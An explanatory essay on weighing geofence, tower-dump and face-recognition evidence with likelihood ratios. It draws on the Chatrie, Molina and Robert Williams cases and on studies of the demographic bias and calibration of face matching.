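Let c be the coverage, which here is the probability that the search returns the offender's phone. Let k be the number of devices that the search returned, and m the number of innocent devices that it would return on average. A list of k devices holds either the offender's phone and k − 1 innocent ones, or k innocent ones. If innocent phones come and go independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. A list of this length is then k/m times as probable if the offender's phone is on it as if it isn't. Sharing the result equally among the k devices gives

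P(a given device is the offender's) = c / [ck + (1 − c)m]

Suppose coverage is 30% and the search would return about 19 innocent devices anyway. The robber's phone has a 30% chance of being on the list, and each device listed has a 1.6% chance of being his. If his phone were certain to be on the list, each would have a 5.3% chance.

Of these inputs, only the count of 19 returned devices was observed. The 30% is an assumption, loosely based on the District Court's finding that about a third of active Google users had Location History switched on. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) suggests that the American share was higher, because the figure appears to include many millions of accounts in countries such as China, where collecting this data is illegal. Some robbers leave their phones at home, which would lower the 30%, although this one seemed to be holding his. The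 average of 19 innocent devices is also an assumption, which an analyst could improve by counting the devices in the same circle at the same hour on other weekdays. If the usual number were ten, a list of 19 would raise each device's chance of being the robber's to 2.4%.

The chance is only 1.6% because the prior was one in a million, even though being on the list is strong evidence. In a city of a million people with one phone each, an innocent person's phone would have a 19 in a million chance of being on the list, and the robber's would have a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio for being on the list is therefore about 15,800.

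Someone who was inside the circle at some point during the hour may also not have been there during the robbery, which took place at about 4:50. Chatrie's lawyers plotted the movements of three other users from the detective's list of nine. One, whom they called Ms. Yellow, had recorded positions inside the credit union but was driving away by 4:36. Another, Mr. Green, appeared in the circle at 4:41 and was in a residential neighbourhood two minutes later. A report that each of them "was in the geofence" would be true, but it would omit that they left before the robbery, which helps to clear them.

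Chatrie's movements fitted much better. According to the Supreme Court, his phone entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area immediately after he left the bank. Suppose that movements like these are 50 times as probable for the robber's phone as for an innocent phone that was in the circle. That LR is invented, but it shows how much a good fit could add. The odds rise from about 1 to 62 to about 50 to 62, which is a probability of 45%. The answer still depends heavily on coverage:

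| Assumed coverage | Chance that each of the 19 devices is the robber's | Chance for one device after a movement pattern with an LR of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 21% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 45% |
| 60% | 3.2% | 62% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 74% |

These figures assume that nobody has examined the other 18 devices. If the police check them and find that none could have been the robber's, the 45% rises to 53%. The remaining 47% is the chance that Google never recorded the robber's phone in the circle.

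To measure the LR instead of using the invented 50, an analyst would need to know how often innocent phones arrive shortly before a given moment and leave straight after it. The other 18 devices are too few to show this, but data from the same place on ordinary days might. Someone who takes "one in three" from the list of names as the starting probability, then applies the LR of 50, would put the chance that Chatrie was the culprit at 96%.

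### What the accuracy circles are worth

A recorded position is an estimate. Google draws a circle around each one and aims for it to contain the user about 68% of the time. Some estimates are accurate to within three metres. The largest circle in the Chatrie data had a radius of about 387 metres and included a restaurant, a hotel, several apartment buildings, a home for older people and two busy streets.

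Google listed a device if the centre of its circle fell inside the geofence, however wide the circle was. Suppose errors are equally likely in every direction and follow a bell curve, and nothing else is known about where the phone was. Even if a phone's 387-metre circle is centred exactly on the 150-metre geofence, the phone then has only a 16% chance of having been inside.

The list may have included at least one phone that never entered the geofence. One user, whom the lawyers called Mr. Blue, appeared inside it at 4:35 and outside it 27 seconds later, apparently while driving along a nearby street. The defence's expert thought he might be a false positive. The government's expert agreed that such searches can return phones that were outside the area and miss phones that were inside it.

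The same bell curve gives an LR for two competing accounts of where a phone was. Let R be the radius of the circle and h the share of such circles that contain the phone. If the recorded point is a distance d₁ from the place in one account and d₂ from the place in the other, then

LR = exp[a(d₂² − d₁²) / R²], where a = −ln(1 − h)

For example, suppose a suspect says he was at home, and the recorded point is 100 metres from the bank and 200 metres from his flat. If the circle has a radius of 100 metres and h is 68%, the point is about 30 times as probable if he was at the bank as if he was at home. If the radius is 387 metres, the LR is only 1.3, so the point barely helps to decide between the two. Without the circles, both records would look the same on a map.

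The formula also depends on the circles being as reliable as Google intended. In *Google Timeline Accuracy Assessment and Error Prediction*, Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) compared phones' Google locations with those from a more accurate GPS receiver carried alongside them. Google's circle contained the true position 52% of the time when the phone could use GPS, and 7% of the time when it relied on Wi-Fi. With h at 52%, the LR of 30 falls to 9, and with h at 7% it falls to 1.2. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, cited the study in a brief supporting Chatrie as evidence that the circles can overstate accuracy. The experiment is old and Google may have improved its estimates since, but an examiner who uses the 68% figure should have some reason to think it holds for the phone and place in question.

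Researchers have developed more careful methods than this bell curve. *A Likelihood Ratio Approach for the Evaluation of Single Point Device Locations* (Spichiger, 2023) addresses how to weigh a single recorded position. An examiner can also take a similar phone to both places and record positions there to see whether a nearby Wi-Fi network tends to shift the estimates in one direction.

*Statistical Methods for the Forensic Analysis of Geolocated Event Data* (Galbraith, Smyth and Stern, 2020) presents methods for judging whether two sets of positions came from the same person or from different people. One method models where people go and calculates an LR directly. The other scores how similar the two sets are, then estimates how much more often the same person would produce such a score than two different people would. Both gave promising results on Twitter posts with locations attached,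 from two large metropolitan areas. Such a method could help show who was using a phone, though it would probably have more trouble separating two people who share a home than two strangers.

*Structuring the Evaluation of Location-Related Mobile Device Evidence* (Casey, Jaquet-Chiffelle and colleagues, 2020) recommends keeping what the examiner observed separate from any claim about where a person was. For example, an examiner can report that Google stored a position for an account at 4:52 without claiming that the account's owner was there.

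### An innocent reason to be there

In March 2019, Zachary McCoy recorded a bike ride in Gainesville, Florida, with a fitness app that used Google's location services. He often rode loops around his neighbourhood. Someone burgled a house less than a mile from his home. McCoy had been near the house with his phone, and the location data showed it passing three times in an hour, which the police found suspicious, according to the Innocence Project.

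McCoy learned of this in January 2020, when Google emailed him that it was about to release his data to the police. *What Are Geofence Warrants?* (The Markup, 2020) quotes his lawyer as saying there was "absolutely nothing that tied Zack to this at all" except his presence on the street. He fought the warrant before Google handed over his personal information, and the police did not pursue him further.

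A burglar might well pass a house three times to see whether anyone is in, but a cyclist who rides loops past it does the same on every ride. If one burglar in 10 passes three times, and so does one innocent phone in 20 near the house, the likelihood ratio for three passes is only 2. Treating each pass as separate evidence would make the ratio far too high, because someone who has passed the house once on a loop will probably pass it twice more.

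Presence at two crime scenes raises the same problem. The detective in Chatrie's case had used geofence warrants before, some covering several locations because there were several robberies. Suppose one person robbed two banks in a city of a million phone users, and each search would return 19 innocent phones. If innocent people visit the two areas independently, the expected number of innocent phones at both is 19 × 19 / 1,000,000, or 0.00036. If the robber's phone has a 30% chance of appearing in both searches, a single phone that appears in both is 99.9% likely to be the robber's.

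But both banks may be on the same main road, where couriers, bus drivers and commuters pass them every afternoon. If one in 20 of the innocent phones near the first bank would also turn up at the second, the expected number of innocent phones at both rises to 0.95, and the probability falls from 99.9% to 31%. The problem is worse if the robber picks targets along a familiar route, because many innocent people use that route too. So before the police treat a match at two scenes as near proof, they need to know how many phones visit both places on ordinary days.

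### A phone that was not with its owner

Just after midnight on 14 March 2018, someone in a white Honda shot and killed Joseph Knight outside his home in Avondale, Arizona. The police asked Google which devices had passed through the same places as the car, and Google returned four accounts. One belonged to Jorge Molina, who owned a white Honda. Someone using his account had also searched for "shooting in Avondale" that night. In December the police arrested him for murder and told him they knew "one hundred percent, without a doubt" that his phone had been at the scene.

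Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder* describes what the police had missed, relying largely on Molina's lawsuit against the city. Text messages and Uber receipts supported his account that he had been at home with a friend. She said goodbye to him at about 12:11, and the shooting happened two miles away at 12:12. One of Molina's old phones was still logged in to his accounts, and his stepfather had been using it. The stepfather also often drove Molina's Honda. Molina spent six days in jail and lost his job, but prosecutors never charged him. In March 2019, police in California arrested the stepfather in connection with the murder.

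The location data may have been accurate about the old phone, but the police wrongly assumed that a phone on Molina's account was with Molina. Suppose they were 95% sure that the killer was carrying the phone, and that there was a 40% chance that Molina had it that night. The probability that Molina had the phone and was the killer is then 95% × 40%, or 38%. More precise location data could raise the 95%, but it would not change the 40% chance that Molina had the phone.

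Together with the phone evidence, the Honda made Molina's household much more suspicious than a stranger's. But his stepfather had access to both the car and the phone, so the likelihood ratio for the combination was probably close to 1 when comparing the two men.

The police also had evidence that the account was on more than one device. According to the lawsuit, Google's data often showed Molina in two places at once. Once it placed him at the retirement community where his mother worked while his debit card was being used at a Walmart across town. Before arresting anyone, the detectives could have checked which device produced the positions near the murder and who used it. Phone records, fingerprints on the handset or messages sent around that time could have helped.

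In Chatrie's case, by contrast, the search found the robber. The footage suggested that the robber had a phone with him, Chatrie's movements fitted the timing of the robbery, and detectives investigated further before a grand jury charged him. He later pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal over the warrant.

That success and the two failures don't show how often a geofence search finds an offender. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, but The Markup found no central record of their use. The Supreme Court also acknowledged uncertainty about how often they work. A useful record would include unsuccessful searches, because most of them never result in a written judgment.

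### What the Supreme Court decided, and the searches that remain

In *United States v. Okello Chatrie*, Judge Richardson (2024) wrote for an appeals panel that the police had not conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The panel reasoned that Chatrie had voluntarily shared two hours of location data with Google. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phones' location records, so the police conduct a search when they obtain them, even if the records cover only two hours and come from a technology company.

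The Court did not decide whether the search was lawful. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and had probable cause at each of the three steps. That court can also consider whether prosecutors may use the evidence even if the search was unlawful, because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional, because the warrant let officers choose whose movements and names to obtain without returning to a magistrate.

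The Fourth Circuit has not yet ruled and will hear argument on 9 December 2026, according to law professor Orin Kerr in Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026). The Fifth Circuit's ruling that all geofence warrants are unconstitutional still stands, and judges there are refusing to sign them. Kerr expects the Fourth Circuit to disagree with that ruling, which could send the question back to the Supreme Court. The day after *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court told two other courts to reconsider their geofence decisions, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

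Google can no longer carry out the search that found Chatrie. In July 2025 it began storing Location History on users' devices instead of its servers, and it says it can't answer geofence warrants for this data as a result. The police have also sent geofence warrants to Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber, but according to an earlier opinion cited by the Supreme Court, Google was the only company known to have responded. Coverage would differ greatly between these companies. For instance, a ride-hailing app's data can only reveal an offender who had the app and was sharing a location with it at the time.

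Another option is a tower dump, in which a phone company discloses every phone that connected to a particular mast during a set period. Users don't have to switch on a special service, so coverage should be much higher than it was for Location History. But the areas are larger. In an earlier Supreme Court case, mast records placed a suspect's phone within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, about five to 150 times the size of the geofence in Chatrie's case.

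Suppose a tower dump has 90% coverage and returns 2,000 phones, about as many as on an ordinary day. Each phone then has a 0.045% chance of being the offender's, and a movement pattern with an LR of 50 would raise that only to about 2%. Comparing dumps from two crime scenes helps, but less than it did with the small geofences. In a city of a million phones, about four innocent phones would appear in both dumps even if people visited the two areas independently. If five phones appeared in both, each would have an 18% chance of being the offender's.

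With a keyword warrant, the police ask a search company who looked up particular words, such as a victim's address, during a set period. Coverage here is the probability that the offender made such a search and that the company can trace it. The innocent people on the list are those who made the search for other reasons. Timing matters a great deal, because few people would look up a private address the day before someone burns the house down, whereas a neighbour who heard gunfire might search for "shooting in Avondale" as readily as the killer.

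## Turning a face-similarity score into evidential weight

An analyst can estimate how many innocent people's phones a geofence search will return by counting the phones there on ordinary days. To weigh a similarity score from a face search, the analyst needs to know how often innocent people score at least as high, which can't be determined from the score alone.

### How a face search works

The police submit a probe image, such as a frame from a shop's camera. The software finds the face, straightens and resizes it, and passes it to a neural network. The network turns the face into a vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, which engineers call an embedding or template. Developers train the network on many photographs of known people until two images of the same person usually produce similar vectors and images of different people don't.

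The software stores a vector for every image in the gallery. It compares the probe's vector u with each stored vector v, often by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. The software then ranks the gallery by score and returns the top candidates. The operator can limit the number of candidates and set a threshold, a minimum score for getting on the list. A higher threshold returns fewer innocent people but misses more offenders. Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy.

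### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% chance

Police sometimes receive the score as a percentage, like the 93% match behind the arrest of Robert Dillon in Florida. The percentage is only a position on the developer's scale. Grother's slides give four algorithms' scores for what appears to be the same pair of photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 gave 6,803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both scores indicate a strong match, because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score as high. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but a weaker match, because one in 500 comparisons between different people would reach it.

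A test by the UK's national measurement institute lets us work out what one system's scores meant. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the Cognitec software that British police used to search custody photographs. The software searched a gallery of about 180,000 images for 401 volunteers. In 3,513 searches the gallery held another photograph of the volunteer, and the right image came first in all but three of them. In another 3,914 searches the gallery held no photograph of the volunteer.

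Scores range from 0 to 1. In 91.9% of the searches for people in the gallery, the right person scored above 0.90, and no innocent person scored that high. The laboratory published error rates at several thresholds, and the difference between the rates at two neighbouring thresholds shows how often the top score fell between those thresholds. The last two columns combine these figures with two assumed values for coverage.

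| Top candidate's score | Searches for people in the gallery | Searches for people not in it | Chance the candidate is right, 50% coverage | Chance the candidate is right, 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5.5% | 0.2% | 96% | 75% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 39% | 7% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

So a top score of 0.72 was a sign that the person was not in the gallery, because a good photograph of the right person nearly always scored higher. A score of 0.93 was stronger evidence of a match than a reader would infer from "93%". Both scores would mean something different with blurred footage or a different gallery.

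A larger gallery contains closer look-alikes, just as a larger DNA database produces more chance matches. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, British police search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, and it holds about 19 million custody images, over 100 times as many as the test gallery. In the test, at a threshold of 0.80, 2.7% of searches for people not in the gallery returned a false candidate. At that threshold, a gallery of 19 million with the same mix of people would return an average of about three false candidates per such search.

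### Good photographs, poor footage and different groups

The best algorithms make very few errors on good photographs. In NIST's one-to-many results from July 2024, an NEC algorithm missed 0.15% of the people in the gallery, at a threshold that gave a false candidate in 0.1% of searches for people who were not in it (ID Tech Wire, *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024). Newer algorithms are probably better. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, and that it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

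These rates don't apply to a typical frame from a security camera. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to the images, which were mostly excellent mugshots, taken with an attendant present and the subject cooperating. The British test also used good photographs, with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) tested how well a commercial system used by forensic laboratories handles poor footage. The faces in the simulated security-camera stills were only about 32 or 64 pixels wide. At a threshold that wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of different people, the system missed 17% of same-person pairs on the stills and 44% on simulated video. That threshold would be far too low for most searches, since about 100 innocent people in a gallery of 100,000 would pass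 it. Raising it would make the system miss more same-person pairs.

Error rates also depend on who is in the probe image. The National Physical Laboratory's results for searches in which the person was not in the gallery were:

| Person in the probe image | False candidate at 0.85 | At 0.80 | At 0.75 | At 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
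| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Suppose coverage is 10% and the top candidate scores above 0.80. The candidate is 99.6% likely to be the right person if the probe shows a white person, but only 53% likely if it shows a Black woman. Innocent people in the gallery who resemble her are at risk of being misidentified, and most of them will also be Black women.

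The size of this gap is uncertain. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. The test gallery also had about 30,000 images of each combination of sex and ethnic group, whereas most of the people British police arrest are white men, so a real gallery would give a white man many more chances to resemble someone in it.

At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false candidates in any group but missed 13% of the Black volunteers, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. Police chiefs raised the threshold after the laboratory found the bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that searches produced fewer potential suspects and got the decision reversed.

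The version the laboratory tested was already out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes Cognitec as saying that later versions are more accurate and much less biased. The Home Office has bought an Idemia algorithm to replace it. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), this algorithm made no errors on the same images at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, but the images were too easy to show how it would perform on bad footage.

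### From a score to a likelihood ratio

To convert a score s into an LR, the analyst compares how often it occurs when two images show the same person and when they show different people:

LR(s) = f(s | same person) / f(s | different people)

Here f is a probability density, which measures how common scores close to s are. The analyst can estimate the LR in five steps:

1. Collect many pairs of images of each kind, under conditions like those of the case. If the police are comparing a dark, grainy still with a custody photograph, every pair should consist of a similar still and a custody photograph.
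2. Score the pairs with the same version and settings of the software that the police used.
3. Fit a curve to the scores of each kind, or fit a single model to both.
4. Take the ratio at the score in the case.
5. Cap the LR at the largest and smallest values that the data can support.

Suppose a candidate scores 0.60, and the analyst has 10,000 same-person pairs and 10 million different-person pairs. Of the same-person pairs, 400 score between 0.59 and 0.61, which is 4%. Four of the different-person pairs score in that range, which is 0.00004%. The likelihood ratio is 4% divided by 0.00004%, or 100,000.

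Four pairs is very few, and another sample could easily have had two or eight, which would make the LR 200,000 or 50,000. A fitted model gives a steadier estimate because it uses all the scores. Logistic regression, a common choice, makes the logarithm of the LR a linear function of the score s, such as log₁₀ LR = −4 + 15s. This also gives an LR of 100,000 at a score of 0.60. At 0.93 it gives almost nine billion, which 10 million comparisons cannot justify, so step 5 is necessary. Geradts used ELUB (empirical lower and upper bounds), which sets the caps from the test data.

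The analyst should use the score itself, not just whether it passed a threshold. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a top score above 0.80 was 37 times as common when the person was in the gallery as when they were not. But scores above 0.90 accounted for most of that difference, and a top score between 0.80 and 0.85 was more common when the person was absent.

The different-person pairs also have to fit the pool. Suppose the pool is a million people, half of them women, and the offender is clearly a man. If the analyst removes the women from the pool, the different-person pairs should consist only of men. Men resemble the offender more than women do, so the LR might fall from 100,000 to 50,000, but the pool also halves, so the odds that the candidate is the offender stay the same. Halving the pool while keeping the LR of 100,000 would count the offender's sex twice. Taking the different-person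 pairs from the top candidates of earlier searches would also be a mistake, because those people are unusually close look-alikes. The LR would then already include a penalty for searching, and accounting for the size of the pool would apply it again.

If a million people are equally likely to be the person in the image, even an LR of 100,000 gives the candidate posterior odds of only about 1 to 10, or about a 9% chance of being that person. If the search covered 100,000 of the million and everyone else in the gallery scored low enough for the police to rule them out, the chance rises to 10%.

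### When one conversion does not suit everyone

In a calibrated likelihood-ratio (LR) system, an LR of 1,000 occurs 1,000 times as often for same-person pairs as for different-person pairs, and the same relationship holds for every other LR value. A system can be calibrated for a population as a whole but not for particular groups within it.

Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, set out to measure this. Few collections of security-camera images include enough people of known identity from each group, so he used image generators to create 4,991 synthetic people, balanced across 18 ancestry groups, gender and age. He rendered them as passport photographs, everyday scenes, degraded security-camera stills and simulated video. He then made 689,484 comparisons, pairing each person's images with others of the same person and with images of other people of the same ancestry and gender.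 He tested the commercial system and seven open-source face recognisers.

False match rates hardly differed between the groups on passport photographs. On stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average false match rate, and European faces had almost no false matches. All eight systems showed the same pattern. Women had 1.4 times the false match rate of men, and people aged 60 to 74 had twice the average.

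Geradts then converted the scores to LRs twice, once with a single calibration for everyone and once with a separate calibration for each group. Comparing the results shows how far the shared calibration misstates a group's LRs. Two different Indonesian people tend to score higher than two different Northern Europeans, so the same score is weaker evidence against an Indonesian suspect, but a shared calibration ignores this. Averaged over seven of the systems and measured relative to the average group, it overstated the LRs of Indonesian faces by a factor of about 2.1 and understated those of Northern European faces by a factor of about 2.6, a more than fivefold gap between the two groups.

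In the example with a pool of a million, the reported LR of 100,000 gave a 9% chance. Correcting the LR by these averages would lower that chance to about 4.5% for an Indonesian suspect and raise it to about 20% for a Northern European one.

Laboratories often summarise a system's performance with Cllr, an error measure that is 0 for perfect LRs and 1 for a system that always gives an LR of 1, but this doesn't reveal the gap between groups. Calibrating each group separately changed the LRs of individual groups without improving the overall Cllr. Better software did not close the gap either, since the newest recogniser had the best Cllr on stills but the widest gap on video. Image quality was not the main cause. Taking it into account cut one recogniser's Cllr on video from 0.44 to 0.26, which is a good reason to match the conditions of the case, but it left the gap between groups unchanged.

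#### Checks on real faces

There was some evidence that the bias came from the image generator and not the recognisers. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates of other synthetic people, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. A generator that makes members of a group look too alike will inflate that group's false matches. When he repeated the test with a second generator, the gap in LRs was about half as large.

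He therefore checked the results against real photographs. On 65,351 faces from the FairFace collection, the commercial system's false match rate for Indian faces was 2.5 times the median, and its rate for white faces was 0.3 times the median. FairFace doesn't identify the people in it, so he could use it only to measure false matches. Two other collections, BFW and RFW, have several photographs of each person, so he could use them to calculate LRs with six of the open-source recognisers.

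On BFW, which has small, cropped images, the shared calibration overstated LRs for Indian faces by a factor of 2.4 and understated them for white faces by a factor of 3.5, relative to the average group. On the cleaner RFW images, both factors were only about 1.3. Results for the other groups were less consistent. LRs for Asian faces were too high on BFW and slightly too low on RFW, while those for Black faces were average on BFW and too high on RFW. I think this is good evidence that the bias is real for Indian and white faces, but not that it is fivefold in any particular case.

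#### Correcting the scores

A laboratory could calibrate separately for each group, but Geradts advises against it, because someone would have to establish the suspect's group and bring it into the calculation. He tried normalising the scores instead, which needs no such labels. The software compares the probe with a fixed set of 600 other faces, and finds the mean m and standard deviation d of those scores. It then replaces the original score s with

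s′ = (s − m) / d

If the face in the probe resembles many people, m is high and the adjusted score falls. A variant that uses only the 100 highest of the 600 scores cut the gap between groups from a factor of 5.6 to 2.3 on synthetic video, but only from 4.9 to 3.6 on stills.

The variant also had a serious drawback. On SCface, a set of real surveillance photographs of 130 people, it gave an LR above 1 to between 4% and 7% of different-person pairs. The plain version gave misleading LRs in only 0.5% of pairs. With the plain version, calibrating entirely on synthetic stills worked almost as well on SCface as calibrating on SCface itself, with a Cllr of 0.020 against 0.018. This is encouraging for laboratories that lack suitable photographs, but Geradts chose this combination after comparing several and wants others to confirm the result on different footage.

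#### Look-alikes, and the limits of the test

Close resemblance was a problem even on passport photographs. Geradts made synthetic "twins" by giving the generator the same description twice. The systems matched 47% to 66% of these pairs and gave 73% to 82% of them an LR above 1. Of the look-alike pairs, 74% to 84% had an LR above 1, and 7% to 9% had an LR above 100. These pairs are not real siblings, but the National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included two identical twins, whose scores against each other were in the normal range for two images of the same person. If the suspect has a twin or brother, the analyst needs to consider that sibling as a separate possibility.

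Some limitations probably make the systems look better than they are. The synthetic people did not age, and their expressions varied little, so their images were easier to match than real ones. The blur and compression were simulated too. Geradts never ran the commercial system on BFW or RFW, so the system's LRs for real people in different groups remain untested.

He also found that a default setting can make a system look better than it is. By default, the commercial software ignored faces whose eyes were too close together in the image, so it failed to process 22% of the images, mostly those of small faces in stills and video. With a lower minimum eye distance, it failed on 3.3%. A laboratory that tested it with the default would have left out many of the hardest images without noticing.

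### Whether a score answers the right question

Some statisticians object to the whole method. In *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, Neumann and Ausdemore (2019) argued that a court wants to know whether a particular suspect left a trace, while an LR based on random pairs is used to assess the more general question of whether two images come from the same unknown person or from two unknown people.

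They also objected that a similarity score doesn't account for how rare the shared features are. Suppose a bloodstain matches the suspect's blood type. If the type is AB negative, which less than 1% of people have, the LR is over 100. If it is O positive, which about 40% have, the LR is only 2.5. But a score that records only "same type" gives the same LR in both cases. Similarly, two images might score 0.60 because both show an unusual face or because both show a very ordinary one.

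In simulations with simple numerical measurements, Neumann and Ausdemore found that LRs based on random pairs tended to be too high, and sometimes favoured a common source when the LR for the specific suspect favoured different sources. Using the suspect's own images to model the scores makes the calculation more specific to the case, but they showed that it can give contradictory results when there are two suspects, A and B. A calculation that starts from A's images can favour B, while one that starts from B's images favours A. They concluded that no score-based LR proposed by then was suitable for reporting evidence in a Bayesian way.

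Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024), in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, replied that all these LRs address the same question, whether the two items have the same source, and differ only in how much information they use. A score contains less information than the images, so its LR is less informative but not wrong. They compare it to a DNA test that examines 10 places on the genome, whose result is still valid even though a newer kit that examines 23 might give a different one.

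They backed this up with a proof. Suppose someone has to choose an action, each possible mistake has a cost, and they always choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let c(π) be that cost given their current probabilities π, and π(E) their probabilities after they take evidence E into account. Then

E[c(π(E))] ≤ c(π)

Decisions that use the score are therefore, on average, at least as good as decisions that ignore it, and decisions that use the full images are at least as good as those that use only the score. The proof assumes that the LRs are accurate for the information they are based on. Because the result is about averages, a score can still mislead in a particular case.

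Boonstra and colleagues thought Neumann and Ausdemore's earlier simulations were unfair for two reasons. The simulations used the specific suspect's true characteristics to calculate his LR, but used only a single measurement of them for the LR it was compared with. They also fixed those characteristics in advance, in one case at a value that would hardly ever occur, instead of drawing suspects at random from the population. The two calculations for A and B disagree because they use different data, and an analyst who used both suspects' data together would get one consistent answer.

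I think the reply shows that score-based LRs are legitimate, but it doesn't remove the practical danger. In one of its own examples, a trace and a reference measurement from the suspect both come out at 5, which gives an LR of about 5.6 in favour of a common source. However, the suspect's true value is 0 and the reference measurement was a fluke. Anyone who knew this would get an LR of 0.013, strong evidence that he is not the source. This could occur in a face search if the suspect's custody photograph happened to catch him at an angle that made him look like the offender. Boonstra and colleagues accept that an examiner who can see that the full data would lower the LR has to take this into account. The police can often check by comparing the footage with several other photographs of the suspect.

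Geradts's results are another example of lost information. A shared calibration can be right on average for everyone with a score of 0.60 but too high for Indonesian suspects and too low for Northern European ones. Normalising the score restores part of the information that Neumann and Ausdemore said was missing, because it accounts for how ordinary the probe face is.

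## Adding other evidence without counting the match twice

If a face search picks out an innocent man because he looks like the offender, he will still look like the offender when a witness sees his photograph. A witness who chooses him from a line-up may only have noticed the resemblance that the software already found, so the police may not have a second, independent piece of evidence.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

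With two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, an analyst updates the odds twice:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR(E₁) × LR(E₂ given E₁)

where

LR(E₂ given E₁) = P(E₂ | H, E₁) / P(E₂ | not H, E₁)

H is again "this person is the offender". If E₁ is a high score in a face search, the innocent person in the second ratio is someone who looks like the offender, not an ordinary member of the public. The analyst can leave E₁ out of the second ratio only if it doesn't change the probability of E₂, whether the person is guilty or innocent.

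Suppose a suspect has a 5% chance of being the offender. The police show a witness his photograph and five fillers, photographs of people known to be innocent. If the suspect is guilty, the witness picks him 50% of the time. If he is innocent, the witness picks someone 30% of the time. All six people fit the description equally well, so the witness picks the suspect a sixth as often, or 5% of the time. A pick of the suspect therefore has an LR of 10 (50% divided by 5%) and raises his chance of being the offender from 5% to 34%.

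Now suppose he is a suspect only because software chose him for his resemblance to the offender. If he is innocent, he probably looks more like the offender than any of the fillers do, and the witness might pick him 40% of the time. The LR is then 50% divided by 40%, or 1.25, and the chance that he is the offender rises from 5% to 6%. The two line-ups would look identical in a case file. These percentages are invented.

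Police usually choose fillers who resemble the suspect, which adds to the problem. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents several people arrested after false matches, explain in their *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that if the suspect is an innocent look-alike, fillers chosen to resemble him will usually resemble the offender less than he does.

A witness can add much more by remembering something the software didn't use, such as a voice or a tattoo that the camera missed. A detective who compares the two photographs, or an analyst who runs them through a second program, is looking at the same faces again. Fingerprints, payment records and phone locations can add more because they don't depend on what anyone looks like.

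A criminal record can also be counted twice. Police in Gainesville, Florida, told The Alligator (2026) that they follow up a match by checking where the person lives and whether they have had run-ins with the police. The address is useful, but if the gallery consists of booking photographs, everyone in it has had a run-in with the police, so the mere fact of one adds no evidence.

### Line-ups that repeated the match

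In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The security footage was dark, and the thief wore a hat and never faced the camera. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* quotes a police report saying that "Facial Recognition came back with a hit" for Robert Williams.

According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Williams, the detective then arranged a six-photo line-up for the shop's security consultant. She had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the footage. The police had told her that the lead came from facial recognition, and she looked at a still of the thief while she chose. She had no first-hand memory of the thief, so her choice repeated the software's comparison with the same poor image.

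Williams's lawyers say the detective left several facts out of his warrant request. The search had returned Williams's expired driving licence photograph but not his current one. The detective suspected the same thief of robbing other shops, and a number plate linked to those thefts had no connection with Williams. Nobody had checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. He was driving home from work outside Detroit. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

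These are one side's allegations, and the case was settled in 2024. But the lawyers quote Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, who told a public hearing that the detective had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Craig also guessed that the technology, used by itself, would misidentify people 96% of the time. If so, a lead would have a 4% chance of being right, close to the 5% in the line-up example.

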